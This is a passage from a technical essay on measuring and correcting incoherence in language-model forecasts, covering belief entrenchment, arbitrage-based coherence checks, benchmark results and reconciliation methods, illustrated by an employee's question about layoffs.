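| Large models | Implied persistence close to the truth | Too high, especially when the true persistence was low |
| Smaller models | Too high, as with people | Not part of the main comparison |

A developer who tested the large models only on next-period forecasts would have concluded that they handled new information well. The fault appeared only in longer-term forecasts, where the employee would also take longest to notice it.

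The size of the five-period fault is hard to judge from the implied persistence, which is the fifth root of the forecast's response to the latest value. Taking a fifth root makes small responses look large. With a true persistence of 0.2, almost none of a departure should remain after five periods. A model that expected 3% to remain would make a negligible error, but its implied persistence would be 0.5. The five- and ten-period results for people have the same problem, so it is better to compare predicted amounts, as in the table of order shortfalls.

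Giving the models more information sometimes made their answers worse. The large models' one-period forecasts became more biased when Bini and colleagues told them what type of process generated the numbers, although the same information had made no difference to people. In a separate test on choices between gambles, the share of rational answers fell by about 29% when the researchers gave models a summary of common human mistakes and told them to avoid these. Simply telling models to act as a rational investor raised the share of rational answers by about 3% on questions about probability and evidence. So adding background to a prompt may not correct a biased forecast, and a developer should compare forecasts with and without it.

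### Do models change their minds in a predictable direction?

The random-series task contains no arguments or news stories. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the layoff question because it measures how a model's position changes while it reasons. Its test cases were forecasting questions from the platforms Metaculus and Polymarket, disputed opinions from an online debating forum, and decisions on whether a machine-learning conference should accept a paper. The models reasoned step by step or debated with a copy of themselves. A second model read the text and rated the starting and final positions on a scale from 0 to 1.

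The Martingale Score is the slope *M* in

final position − first position = *c* + *M* × first position + remaining change,

where *c* is a constant. If a model follows the martingale property, its first position shouldn't predict the change, so *M* should be zero. A positive *M* means that high positions tend to rise and low ones tend to fall. With *M* = 0.2 and *c* = −0.1, for example, a model that starts at 80% ends at 86% on average, and one that starts at 20% ends at 14%.

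He and colleagues found predictable changes of this kind, which they call "belief entrenchment", across models, subjects and instructions. Forecasting was among the subjects most prone to it, and GPT-4o among the models. Where the outcomes were known, higher entrenchment scores were associated with worse Brier scores, so the added confidence doesn't seem justified.

Noise is less of a problem here than in the error-on-revision test. Random error in the first rating makes *M* more negative, because a first position that is too high by chance is likely to be followed by a lower one. Positive scores therefore appear despite this noise. Systematic error is a more serious concern, because the second model might rate a longer, more one-sided argument as more confident than it is. Several different models gave consistent ratings, but they could all share this tendency.

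The score also misses some faults. A model that always ends 10 points higher than it started has a score of zero, even though the change is predictable. And a positive score doesn't show whether the model started out too cautious or ended up too sure, though the link with worse Brier scores suggests the second.

The two studies of models measure different things, so their results can both be true. Bini and colleagues measured how much weight a model gives to the latest value, while He and colleagues measured whether reasoning strengthens the position a model started with. The first study found that large models responded almost correctly to new numbers one period ahead, and the second found predictable changes nearly everywhere. A model could read a chart well and still become more committed to its first opinion about a company as it reasons. The overestimates in *SocietyBench* concern the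 level of a forecast, not its response to news.

Neither study of revisions includes a model released in 2026, and the one by He and colleagues doesn't compare horizons. A developer can test a current assistant without waiting for outcomes by randomly choosing which conversations include the news. Every conversation would give the same history of the employer's orders, with a persistence of 0.6. Half would add that orders are now 10% below normal, and the other half that they are normal. The average predictions of the two groups should differ by 6 points for the next quarter and by 0.8 points in five quarters. Random variation in the answers makes the comparison less precise but doesn't bias it. If single answers vary by about 5 points, 100 conversations in each group give a standard error of 0.7 points. That is small enough to distinguish the correct difference of 0.8 points in five quarters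 from the 6.5 points of an assistant that expects most of the drop to last.

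## Automatic checks on a set of predictions

Testing whether an advisor overreacts to news requires waiting for news or having a log of its past revisions. Contradictions between predictions made on the same day are easier to find, because a program can write the questions, collect the answers and compare them within minutes, even if some of the predictions are about events ten years away.

### From one question to a set of related ones

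Suppose the employee asks how likely layoffs are within a year. The steps below adapt the method of Paleka and colleagues to this question:

1. Rewrite the question with fixed dates and a clear definition, such as "Will the company announce between 1 January and 31 December 2027 that it is cutting at least 50 jobs?"
2. Have a language model write related questions. These could ask about the same event by 31 March 2027 and by 31 December 2029, about a first announcement between April and December 2027, and about no announcement in 2027.
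3. Have a second model call confirm the logical relations, for instance that any announcement that counts for March also counts for December. Discard the questions that fail.
4. Put each remaining question to the assistant in a fresh session, as a different user would.
5. Calculate how far the answers are from a coherent set.
6. Flag the set if the distance exceeds a threshold, and record which answers conflict.

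Mismatched wording can make two correct answers look contradictory. If the March question counts announcements and the December question counts jobs already cut, 20% for March and 15% for December may both be right. Such slips are easy to miss. Paleka and colleagues print a sample question about whether SpaceX will land people on Mars "before 2030", but its detailed rules count landings until 31 December 2030. For their combined questions, they used a model to write the text but calculated the dates by rule.

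Rolling targets such as "within three months" cause a similar problem if the program runs over several days or the assistant is wrong about today's date. Every prompt should state today's date and a fixed deadline.

If the assistant searches the web, one session may find a report about cost cuts that another misses. The two answers may then differ even though each is reasonable given the evidence it used. Giving every session the same search results isolates faults in the forecasting. A second run with live searches shows how much the answers conflict in actual use.

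Random variation can also put two answers in the wrong order. Suppose the assistant's answers average 10% for March and 12% for December, and single answers have a standard deviation of 5 points. A single pair of answers will then be reversed 39% of the time, compared with about 0.2% if the averages are 10% and 30%. Averaging 25 answers to each question cuts the 39% to 8%, so repeating the questions shows whether a conflict is more than noise. Conflicts often are more than noise. In the tests by Andrews and Sarkar, GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five runs 95% of the time, and averaging the runs reduced its incoherence only modestly.

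### Dutch books and arbitrage profit

Suppose the assistant puts the chance of layoffs by the end of March 2027 at 20%, and by the end of December at 15%. Each probability can be treated as the price of a ticket that pays $100 if layoffs happen by that date. An opponent sells the assistant a March ticket for $20 and buys a December ticket from it for $15.

| What happens | Opponent's gain on the March ticket | On the December ticket | Total |
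|---|---|---|---|
| Layoffs by the end of March | −$80 | $85 | $5 |
| Layoffs later in 2027 | $20 | $85 | $105 |
| No layoffs in 2027 | $20 | −$15 | $5 |

The opponent gains at least $5 whatever happens, so the two bets are a Dutch book. Nobody has to place them, because the gain only measures how badly the answers conflict. Dividing the sure gain by the total stake allows sets of different sizes to be compared. The two tickets have a total face value of $200, so the opponent gains 5/200 = 0.025 per unit staked. The *arbitrage profit* is the largest sure gain per unit staked from any combination of bets.

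A computer can find it with a linear program, a standard method for maximising a quantity subject to limits that involve only sums and fixed multiples. Let *p*ᵢ be the stated probability of event *i*. Let *M*ᵢⱼ be 1 if event *i* happens in outcome *j*, and 0 if it doesn't. The outcomes are the separate ways things could turn out, like the three rows of the table. Let *b*ᵢ be the stake on event *i*, with a negative stake for a bet against it. The program chooses the stakes that make *v* as large as possible, subject to

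Σᵢ *b*ᵢ(*M*ᵢⱼ − *p*ᵢ) ≥ *v* for every outcome *j*, and Σᵢ |*b*ᵢ| ≤ 1.

The best *v* is the arbitrage profit. It always equals the measure described earlier, which is the size of the smallest adjustment that makes all the answers coherent, where size means the largest change to any one answer. In the example, the smallest adjustment changes the answers for both deadlines to 17.5%, moving each by 2.5 points. No smaller adjustment works, because the answers are 5 points apart and at least one must move by at least half that amount.

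To see why the two quantities match, suppose the chance really were 17.5% at both deadlines. Each ticket would then be mispriced by 2.5 points, so no combination of bets could gain more than 0.025 per unit staked on average. A guaranteed gain can't exceed the average gain, so 0.025 is also the most an opponent can guarantee, and the opponent's two bets achieve it. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) gives a short general proof that some set of bets always reaches this maximum. The result was known long before anyone applied it to language models.

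The stakes also show which answers conflict. For the employee's original answers of 15%, 10% and 30%, the program bets only on the first two.

Checking predictions about one event with several deadlines takes little calculation. Three deadlines allow only four outcomes, since the first announcement must fall in one of three windows or come after all of them. But ten unrelated yes-or-no events allow 1,024 outcomes, and thirty allow over a billion. Dragonevskiy notes that checking a large set completely is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Checking only pairs of answers is quick but can miss conflicts. If the assistant gives a 40% chance that the first layoffs come in 2027, 40% for 2028 and 40% for 2029, any two of these answers are consistent, but all three add up to 120%.

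### How large a conflict should count

Paleka and colleagues also measure incoherence by an opponent's sure gain, but they assume a market in which prices move as the opponent trades. Under their formula, the same gap counts for more when the probabilities are close to 0% or 100%. For two answers *p* and *q* in the wrong order, it is

−2 ln(√(*pq*) + √((1 − *p*)(1 − *q*))).

They count a set as failing if the result is 0.01 or more, which is about the result for a forecaster who gives one party a 50% chance of winning an election and the other 60%.

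By this formula, predictions of 20% by March and 15% by December score 0.004 and pass. The employee's 15% and 10% score 0.006 and also pass. But 6% and 1% score 0.022 and fail, although the gap is 5 points and the arbitrage profit is 0.025 in all three cases. Treating the last pair as worse makes sense because one answer is six times the other. Still, a developer who wants to find conflicts like the employee's needs a lower threshold, and will have to average repeated answers so that noise doesn't cause failures.

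Scores are comparable only between sets with the same structure. Adding questions can raise the arbitrage profit but never lower it, so an assistant that answers fourteen questions will tend to look worse than one that answers three.

### Arbitrage profit in current models

The 15 models that Andrews and Sarkar tested differed far more in coherence than in accuracy, although ranking them by either measure gave largely the same order. Across 100 combinations of a stock and a date, the least coherent model's average arbitrage profit was almost a hundred times that of the most coherent one, but the models' Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216.

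The difference in arbitrage profit was statistically significant for 101 of the 105 pairs of models, but the difference in Brier score was significant for only 32. The training data for some models may have included the outcomes, which would improve their Brier scores. Exposure to the outcomes can't explain the models' incoherence, because a model that had memorised every outcome would be perfectly coherent.

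Even GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent model, had conflicts too large to be rounding errors. Rounding to four decimal places can create a profit of at most 0.00005, but the profit was at least 0.001 in 48 of the 100 cases and at least 0.01 in six.

Andrews and Sarkar used this model for all their further experiments, so the results may not hold for other models. In one experiment, they asked about up to four days of returns. Incoherence rose when they added questions that linked the days, such as whether the stock would rise on both of the first two. To check whether this was just the effect of asking more questions, they compared two kinds of sets, each with eight questions. Only in the first kind did two of the answers have to add up to another answer, and incoherence was 0.2 percentage points higher there. The employee could similarly ask for the chance of layoffs and a loss in the fund,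 the chance of layoffs and no loss, and the overall chance of layoffs.

The events were one to four days ahead, except in a small experiment that used the stock's return on the first trading day after the second, fifth or tenth anniversary of the forecast.

| Date of the return | Average arbitrage profit |
|---|---|
| Next trading day | 0.0021 |
| In 2 years | 0.0080 |
| In 5 years | 0.0070 |
| In 10 years | 0.0077 |

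Incoherence was three to four times as high for the distant dates as for the next day, but it didn't grow between two years and ten. The distant questions also had longer instructions, which told the model to assume the stock would still be listed. Small changes to the instructions affected coherence elsewhere in the study, so distance may not be the cause. Each question was about a single day's return, not the total return over the years before it. Andrews and Sarkar didn't compare answers for different anniversaries, so they didn't test for the employee's kind of contradiction, between a near deadline and a later one.

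### Remarks, headlines and formats

Users rarely ask a question without adding other remarks. Andrews and Sarkar added one of seven short remarks to the prompt, and most of the remarks raised incoherence significantly, in the worst cases about tenfold. The largest increases came when the user said they knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of about 70%, and when the user said they felt optimistic. Mentioning a phone battery at 70% or a cup of coffee that morning also had an effect.

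The model may be moving every answer towards the number in the remark, though the study didn't test this explanation. Suppose an assistant would give 30% for layoffs in one session and 70% for no layoffs in another. If the user makes the same remark mentioning 70% in both sessions, and each answer moves a quarter of the way towards that number, the answers become 40% and 70%, which add up to 110% instead of 100%.

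Relevant information didn't reliably make the answers more coherent either. A count of how often past returns had fallen in each range did, but instructions to start from those counts and then apply judgment made the answers much less coherent, as did a recent headline about the company. An employee who pastes in news about their employer may therefore get answers that are better informed but less consistent with each other.

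Dragonevskiy found that the format of a question also affects a model's answers. Bets that combined answers to differently formatted questions, or to a claim and its negation, gained up to 0.15 per unit staked. The test used questions about facts, not forecasts, and its models had 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, far fewer than those behind commercial assistants.

### Earlier tests of forecasting models

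Researchers began testing language models' forecasts this way a few years earlier. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, wrote 50 questions about quantities that can move in only one direction. For example, the number of people who have ever climbed Mount Everest can't fall, and the men's 100-metre record can't get slower. They asked the models for each quantity in 2025, 2028, 2032, 2036 and 2040.

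The score for each set of five answers ran from 0, for the right order, to 1, for a complete reversal, and anything above 0.2 counted as a strong violation. Swapping the answers for two neighbouring years scores only 0.05, so a strong violation means the answers were badly out of order. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo had strong violations on 42% of the questions and GPT-4 on 16%. Both models are long out of date, but the test is still useful because it covers amounts at several horizons. For the employee, a program could prompt the advisor for the total number of jobs the company will have cut by the end of 2027, 2029 and 2036.

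Fluri and colleagues also asked the same questions in different words. By repeating questions with identical wording, they found that randomness could account for less than a fifth of the strong violations. They warn that some of their reworded questions may have differed in meaning, and that a model that passes simple checks may still be unreliable.

Paleka and colleagues extended the approach to ten rules and checked the results against real outcomes. Some of their questions came from forecasting platforms, and they generated others from news articles. The table shows three of the rules. The correlations are between a model's incoherence and its Brier score, so a positive number means less coherent models were less accurate. The last column shows how often OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed each check.

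| Rule | Correlation, platform questions | Correlation, news questions | Failures by o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event is no more likely than something it implies | 0.51 | 0.21 | 27% and 18% |
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 | 58% and 52% |
| The chance of A and B is the chance of A times the chance of B given A | 0.92 | 0.71 | 41% and 66% |
| All ten rules together | 0.62 | 0.49 | |

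The employee's answers broke the first rule. O1-mini failed this rule less often than the other two, which is unsurprising because answers pass as long as they rise with the deadline. The multiplication rule is more demanding, and a program can apply it to deadlines too. If the assistant gives 10% for layoffs by March and 30% by December, the program can prompt it for the probability of no layoffs in the rest of 2027 if there are none by March. The only consistent answer is 0.70/0.90, or about 78%. If the assistant says 90%, it has contradicted itself, even though its first two answers pass the first rule.

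The correlations come from little more than a dozen forecasters, but they don't seem to reflect only the models' general ability. The models' error rates on a test of college-level knowledge correlated less strongly with their Brier scores (0.55 and 0.38) than incoherence did (0.62 and 0.49). Paleka and colleagues have also published 3,000 checks on questions whose outcomes are due by the end of 2028. Developers can use these checks now to compare models on longer-range forecasts.

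### Why another benchmark found almost no contradictions

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) reports far better results from Prophet Arena, a benchmark built on events from the prediction market Kalshi. When exactly one of several outcomes had to happen, every model's probabilities added up to 100%, within a small tolerance, in more than 99% of cases. When one outcome implied another, as a bitcoin price above $220,000 implies one above $200,000, the models gave the implied outcome at least as high a probability between 90% and 99.9% of the time. Yang and colleagues count even the slightest violation as an error, while Paleka and colleagues ignore small ones, so a more lenient standard can't explain the better scores on this second rule.

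The way a model is asked for predictions can probably affect how consistent they are. Prophet Arena's prompt lists all the outcomes of an event and asks for their probabilities in one reply. It also includes the latest market prices, which traders have usually kept in a sensible order, so a model could score well on a consistency check just by staying close to them.

Andrews and Sarkar's experiments support this explanation, because asking all 14 questions together nearly eliminated a single model's incoherence. Pairing each event with its opposite also reduced incoherence, but pairing more loosely connected events increased it. So the benefit seems to come from seeing the questions that constrain an answer, not from answering several at once. Yang and colleagues interpret their scores as a sign of mature logical skill. That may be true when a model sees the whole set, but the employee asks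 one question per conversation.

### Answers that break no rule but look wrong

Paleka and colleagues point out that answering 50% to everything satisfies several of the ten rules. For example, repeating one number for every deadline never makes an event less likely by a later deadline than by an earlier one. Extreme confidence can also satisfy the rules. Dragonevskiy found that the largest model tested had almost no measured incoherence on some checks, but was also close to certain about most of its answers. A program therefore needs further checks for answers that follow the rules but are implausible.

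For deadlines, it can calculate the implied risk per quarter and flag any set in which that risk changes by more than, say, a factor of four from one window to the next. Of the two sets of answers compared earlier, this rule would flag 10%, 12% and 40% but not 10%, 30% and 50%. It would also flag the ordinary forecasters' 40% and 41% for the fall of the Syrian regime, but not the superforecasters' 15% and 24%.

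The factor of four is arbitrary, and a developer should adjust it after looking at some of the flagged sets. The deadlines also shouldn't be too close together, because a little noise can then change the implied risk a lot. If the 12% had come out as 14%, the implied risk for the rest of 2027 would have doubled. A scheduled event can justify a jump, but an assistant that has just seen the jump may invent an event to explain it. It is safer to ask in a separate session which dated events could affect layoffs, and then check whether any of them matches the jump.

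For amounts, the program can check whether ranges widen with the horizon. Suppose the assistant gives an 80% range of −14% to 29% for the fund's return over one year, and 20% to 60% for its total return over ten. The second range is slightly narrower, which would require the fund's ups and downs to cancel out almost perfectly. The check has to depend on the kind of quantity, because the range for the *average* yearly return should narrow over longer horizons. Some totals can also become more certain with time, such as the number of employees at a factory that will close in 2029, which is easier to predict for 2030 than for 2028.

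A range also implies probabilities. If the 80% range is −14% to 29%, and outcomes above and below it are equally likely, there is a 10% chance of losing more than 14%. An assistant that elsewhere gives a 25% chance of losing more than 20% has contradicted itself, and the program can include both answers when it calculates arbitrage profit.

A model's ranges can have sensible widths relative to one another and still all be too narrow. In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) asked 11 models for 90% ranges on 1,000 questions about quantities in the news, with outcomes at most a few months ahead. The ranges contained the true value only 61.5% to 79.1% of the time. Comparing a model's answers with one another would not have revealed this, so a developer also needs a record of outcomes.

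Another check uses common sense about causes. The assistant should normally give a higher chance of layoffs if orders fall by 30% than if they fall by 10%, though no law of probability requires it. *OptimismBench* (2026) includes a test of this type, called dose-response monotonicity. Five recent models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, reversed the expected order in 28% to 33% of the English cases. They rarely broke the rule that two events together can't be more likely than either one alone, with error rates between 0% and 10%. A model that has learned the rules of probability may still misjudge how much a larger cause should matter.

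Finally, the program can compare the assistant's probabilities with its explanation. A second model can read the explanation with the probabilities removed and estimate what probability it conveys. If the assistant writes that the employee's job is safe this year, the second model might estimate a 5% chance of layoffs, and the program would flag a stated chance of 30%. Yang and colleagues used a model in a similar role, to rate how well forecasters' explanations led to their final probabilities. On 170 explanations, its ratings differed from people's by an average of 0.37 points on a 1-to-5 scale. That is encouraging, but close agreement was easier to reach because the forecasters' average ratings all lay between about 2 and 4.

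Statements about timing are easier to check because they have a numerical meaning. If the assistant gives 10%, 30% and 50% for the three deadlines and writes that most of the danger is in the next few months, the program can calculate that only a fifth of the total risk falls before April 2027.

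## Correcting predictions that conflict

When an assistant's predictions conflict, it still has to give the employee an answer. Putting all the questions in one prompt prevents many conflicts, but employees usually ask only one question. The assistant can write the related questions itself, answer each in a fresh session, and correct the answers as a set before it replies.

### Averaging repeated answers

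The simplest correction is to answer the same question several times and report the average. If the answers have mean *m* and variance *v*, then for either outcome *y*,

average of (answer − *y*)² = (*m* − *y*)² + *v*.

The average of several answers has a better Brier score than the single answers have on average, and the difference is exactly the variance of those answers. If the single answers have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the score improves by 0.0025 whether or not the predicted event happens.

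*AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on a forecasting system built from language models, measured a gain of about this size. Single forecasts scored 0.1182, and averages of ten scored 0.1140. The median worked equally well. In a separate test, most of the improvement came from the first five forecasts.

Some developers average log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), instead of probabilities, but the guarantee doesn't hold for log-odds. The log-odds average of 1% and 50% is 9%. If the event happens, 9% scores 0.83, which is worse than the two original answers' average score of 0.62. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) prefers log-odds for practical reasons, though it found no consistent advantage.

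Averaging removes noise, but not conflicts that the model produces every time.

An assistant can also average its answers to differently worded versions of a question. *Probability Contracts* (Chen and Li, 2026) studied this with problems whose correct probabilities can be calculated. In one problem, the correct probability was 69%, but a commercial service called Jev gave 84% in a yes-or-no format and 97% when it had to choose between two options. The average, 90.5%, has a better expected Brier score than picking one of the two answers at random, but a worse score than the 84% answer.

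It can also lead to a worse decision. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0.10 for declining to answer, so answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above 90%. Someone who sees 84% declines and loses 0.10, while someone who sees 90.5% answers and loses 0.31 on average, because the answer is wrong 31% of the time.

### Moving to the nearest coherent set

A second method makes the answers consistent while keeping the sum of squared changes as small as possible. For a series of deadlines, this means averaging neighbouring answers that are out of order. If an average then conflicts with an earlier answer, the method includes that answer in the average too.

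| Chance of layoffs by the end of | March 2027 | June 2027 | September 2027 | December 2027 | December 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 20% | 25% | 12% | 30% | 50% |
| After averaging June and September | 20% | 18.5% | 18.5% | 30% | 50% |
| After including March | 19% | 19% | 19% | 30% | 50% |

The same principle applies to other rules. Suppose the assistant gives a 10% chance that layoffs are announced by March, 40% that they are announced by December, and 20% that they are first announced between April and December. If the first two figures are kept, the last should be 30%. The nearest coherent set divides the 10-point gap equally among the three predictions, giving 13.3%, 36.7% and 23.3%.

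Correcting a large set of predictions all at once can take too much computation. *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*, by Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues, describes a method that corrects small groups of related predictions in turn. It repeats the cycle because correcting one group can make another inconsistent. No step can increase the total squared error, so a developer can stop early without making the predictions less accurate overall.

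### Why the total error cannot rise

Let *x* be the list of original answers, *z* the nearest coherent list, and *y* the list of outcomes, coded 0 or 1. The total squared error of the original answers is |*x* − *y*|², the sum of the squared differences between *x* and *y*.

The proof needs two facts. The list of outcomes is itself coherent, because a forecaster who was certain of what would happen would give exactly those numbers. And a weighted average of two coherent lists is coherent, because averaging the two probability distributions behind them would produce it. Moving from *z* a fraction *t* of the way towards *y* therefore gives another coherent list, which can't be closer to *x* than *z* is:

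|*x* − *z* − *t*(*y* − *z*)|² ≥ |*x* − *z*|².

Expanding the left-hand side and dividing by *t* gives

−2(*x* − *z*)·(*y* − *z*) + *t*|*y* − *z*|² ≥ 0,

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. This is true however small *t* is, so (*x* − *z*)·(*y* − *z*) can't be positive. It follows that

|*x* − *y*|² = |*x* − *z*|² + |*z* − *y*|² − 2(*x* − *z*)·(*y* − *z*) ≥ |*x* − *z*|² + |*z* − *y*|².

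The total squared error falls by at least |*x* − *z*|², however the questions resolve. In the table, three answers moved by 1, 6 and 7 points, so the total falls by at least 0.0086, or 0.0017 per question. The true probabilities are also coherent, so the same proof shows that the corrected answers are closer to them overall than the original ones.

Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, prove the result for every continuous proper scoring rule, using a measure of distance that matches the rule. They also show that no other set of answers is guaranteed to score at least as well as a coherent set. Mohri, Schneider and Wu (2025), in *Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement*, extend the guarantee to language models that should respond the same way to reworded prompts, including cases where even the ideal model wouldn't be perfectly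 consistent.

### Why the answer the user asked for can still get worse

The guarantee covers the sum of the squared errors, but the employee may care about only one answer. Suppose they asked only about September, and the correction raised the assistant's answer from 12% to 19%. If there are no layoffs by then, the squared error of that answer rises from 0.014 to 0.036. The March and June answers, which the employee never saw, improve by more than this.

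Yuan and colleagues make the same point with their election example, where moving to the nearest coherent set changes the conflicting predictions of 40% and 50% to 45% each. If the correct figures were 40% and 30%, the correction has made the first prediction wrong.

A weighted average stays closer to the more accurate answer, if the developer knows which one that is. If the assistant's past one-year answers had a quarter of the error variance of its three-month answers, the one-year answer gets four times the weight, and the employee's original 15% and 10% both become 11% instead of 12.5%. The guarantee now applies to the weighted total.

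The corrected answers can also be implausible. Giving 19% for March, June and September implies that layoffs can't begin between April and September. A developer could require a minimum risk in each quarter, but the correction would then no longer be certain to help. For example, if layoffs came in March, the outcomes would be 1 for every deadline. That breaks the new requirement, so the proof would not cover this case.

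### Making quarterly, yearly and longer totals agree

Forecasters call the corresponding correction for amounts *reconciliation*. In *Forecasting with Temporal Hierarchies*, Athanasopoulos, Hyndman and colleagues (2015) forecast one quantity separately over periods of different lengths, then adjust all the forecasts so that those for short periods add up to those for long ones. *Dynamic Mortality Forecasting via Mixed-Frequency State-Space Models* (2026) uses this approach to make monthly and yearly forecasts of deaths agree.

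In the earlier example, the profits predicted for the four quarters add up to $45 million, but the assistant predicted $60 million for the year. Let *d* be the gap of $15 million, *V* the error variance of the yearly forecast, and *v*ᵢ that of quarter *i*. If the errors are unrelated, the best correction lowers the yearly forecast by

*dV* / (*V* + Σ*v*ᵢ)

and raises each quarter's forecast by *dv*ᵢ / (*V* + Σ*v*ᵢ). The less reliable a forecast is, the further it moves.

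Athanasopoulos and colleagues compare three ways to set the variances. A developer can estimate a separate variance for each position, such as the first quarter, or one variance for all periods of the same length. A developer who has no record of past errors can assume that variance is proportional to the length of the period, so that a year has four times the variance of a quarter.

| Assumption about errors | Profit for the year | Profit for the first quarter |
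|---|---|---|
| Before correction | $60 million | $10 million |
| Same variance for all five forecasts | $57 million | $13 million |
| Variance proportional to length | $52.5 million | $11.9 million |
| Standard deviation of $4 million for the year and $1 million for each quarter | $48 million | $10.75 million |

*A Forecast Combination Framework for Hierarchical and Grouped Time Series Reconciliation* (2026) shows that reconciled forecasts are weighted averages of direct and indirect forecasts. In the last row, the direct forecast for the year is $60 million and the indirect one, the sum of the quarterly forecasts, is $45 million. Weights of 20% and 80% give a reconciled forecast of $48 million.

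Athanasopoulos and colleagues tested the method on 1,428 monthly and 756 quarterly series from a forecasting competition. On the monthly series, assuming error variance proportional to the length of the forecast period, the method cut the errors of yearly forecasts by 25% for one standard forecasting method and 33% for another. It cut the errors of monthly forecasts by less than 4%. Adding up the monthly forecasts was enough to cut the yearly errors by 20% and 29%, so much of the yearly gain came from dropping poor yearly forecasts.

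On the quarterly series, weights that assumed variance proportional to length made one method's quarterly forecasts 5.5% worse, while weights based on a separate variance estimate for each length made them 1.1% better. In simulations, reconciliation made almost no difference when the forecasting model was exactly right. It helped most when software had to choose a model using only four years of data.

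For the fund, the same method works with log returns. Suppose the assistant predicts a 7% return for each of the next ten years when asked about them one at a time, but 40% for the whole decade. Ten years at 7% compound to 97%. If variance is proportional to the length of the period, the reconciled predictions are 66% for the decade and 5.2% for each year. An assistant that corrects only the ten-year figure treats its yearly forecasts as perfect.

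Reconciliation is meant for expected values. Applying it to medians could change answers that were all correct. The assistant also shouldn't estimate its reliability from how much its repeated answers vary, because a model that gives the same wrong number every time would seem perfectly reliable.

### Rereading the reasoning behind the answers

A model often can't tell from the numbers alone which of two conflicting answers is better, but the explanations might help. For example, one session might give a 15% chance of layoffs by March after finding a report of an upcoming board vote, while another misses the report and gives 10% by December. A model that reads both explanations can raise the December estimate instead of averaging the two.

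Yuan and colleagues trained a model to do this. For each forecasting question, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 wrote related questions about the opposite event, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen, and a chain of events in which each implies the next. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 searched the web, answered each question separately and explained its answer. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, then read all the questions, answers and explanations in a group, which averaged about seven questions, and gave a new probability for each question.

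They trained the smaller model to minimise

0.33 × *accuracy loss* + 0.34 × *distance moved* + 0.33 × *inconsistency*.

The accuracy loss is the Brier score on the original questions. The distance moved is the mean squared change from GPT-5.1's answers, which discourages needless changes. The inconsistency term averages the following penalties over the related sets:

- for an event and its opposite, (*p* + *q* − 1)²;
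- for alternatives of which exactly one must happen, (sum of the probabilities − 1)²;
- for a chain, five times the average amount by which each probability exceeds the next one, counting zero when they are in order.

The employee's original predictions of 15%, 10% and 30% form a chain. The first exceeds the second by 5 points and the second doesn't exceed the third, so the penalty is 5 × 0.025, or 0.125. The last two terms can be calculated without outcomes, so the related questions could contribute to training even though nobody had recorded their answers.

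The test used 1,587 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark that draws on prediction markets and public datasets. ForecastBench released these questions between May and July 2026, after both models' training data ended. GPT-5.1 could search only pages published before each question's release. All the training questions had resolved by the end of February. The scores give equal weight to market and dataset questions.

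| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in ordering violations |
|---|---|---|
| Trained reviewer | −9.3% | −82.5% |
| Average of ten answers | −6.6% | −53.5% |
| Nearest coherent set | −2.8% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 told to make the numbers agree, without explanations | +4.0% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 as reviewer, with explanations but no training | −5.8% | −2.2% |
| Trained reviewer without explanations | −2.7% | −79.4% |
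| Trained reviewer that saw ten answers to the same question | −8.9% | −49.8% |
| Trained reviewer with no penalty for inconsistency | −9.7% | −37.4% |

The explanations account for most of the gain in accuracy. Without them, the trained reviewer did no better than the nearest-set method. GPT-5.1 removed every violation when told to, but its forecasts became less accurate.

Consistency seems to have contributed little to accuracy. The reviewer was about as accurate without the inconsistency penalty, or with ten answers to the same question instead of answers to related ones. Its advantage over a plain average of ten answers was statistically significant for consistency but not for the Brier score. For an employee who wants a single accurate prediction, averaging may be nearly as useful. The trained reviewer is more clearly useful for keeping accurate answers from contradicting each other.

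The nearest-set method may have gained so little partly because it treats the answers to the original and opposite questions as equally reliable. GPT-5.1 scored 0.176 on the opposite questions and 0.152 on the originals, so the method tends to pull the better answer towards the worse one. A developer could still apply it after the trained reviewer to remove the remaining violations. By the proof above, this can't increase the total squared error over the group.

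Having a model read the explanations behind several forecasts doesn't always work better than averaging the forecasts. In *AIA Forecaster*, a model that read ten forecasts of the same event and wrote a new one scored 0.1168, worse than the 0.1140 from averaging (lower is better). A model that identified what the forecasts disagreed about and searched the web to settle it scored 0.1125. This version replaced the average only when it was highly confident in its change. For the employee's question, the assistant could likewise look up whether the board vote is in March.

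### Repairing answers that break no rule

FutureSearch, a company that sells forecasts made by AI agents, also repairs combinations of forecasts that are coherent but implausible. FutureSearch's *The best forecasters agree with themselves* gives the example of an agent that puts an 8% chance on Russia invading a European country other than Ukraine, and 7% on it invading Austria. Together, these forecasts imply that if Russia invades any such country, there is an 88% chance that it invades Austria. A sensible repair lowers the Austria forecast a lot and raises the broader one a little.

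In the study, nine agents each forecast the same 1,430 yes-or-no questions. The questions had already resolved, but the agents could search only a frozen copy of the web from before the outcomes. A reviewing model then looked for groups of related forecasts and repaired them, working in date order so that it couldn't use later questions. FutureSearch measured each agent's inconsistency by how far the repairs moved its forecasts, in percentage points per question.

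The most accurate agent, built on Claude Opus 5, needed the smallest repairs, at 0.96 points per question, while the least accurate, built on Claude Sonnet 5, needed the largest, at 2.04 points. Across all nine agents, the rank correlation between consistency and accuracy was 0.85. Differences in consistency were statistically significant for 26 of the 36 pairs of agents, compared with 22 pairs for differences in Brier score.

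The repairs improved every agent's Brier score, by between 0.0003 and 0.0031, though only four of the improvements were statistically significant. Agents that needed larger repairs tended to improve more. Most questions had no related questions, so the reviewer left their forecasts unchanged. The forecasts it did change improved by an average of 0.0048.

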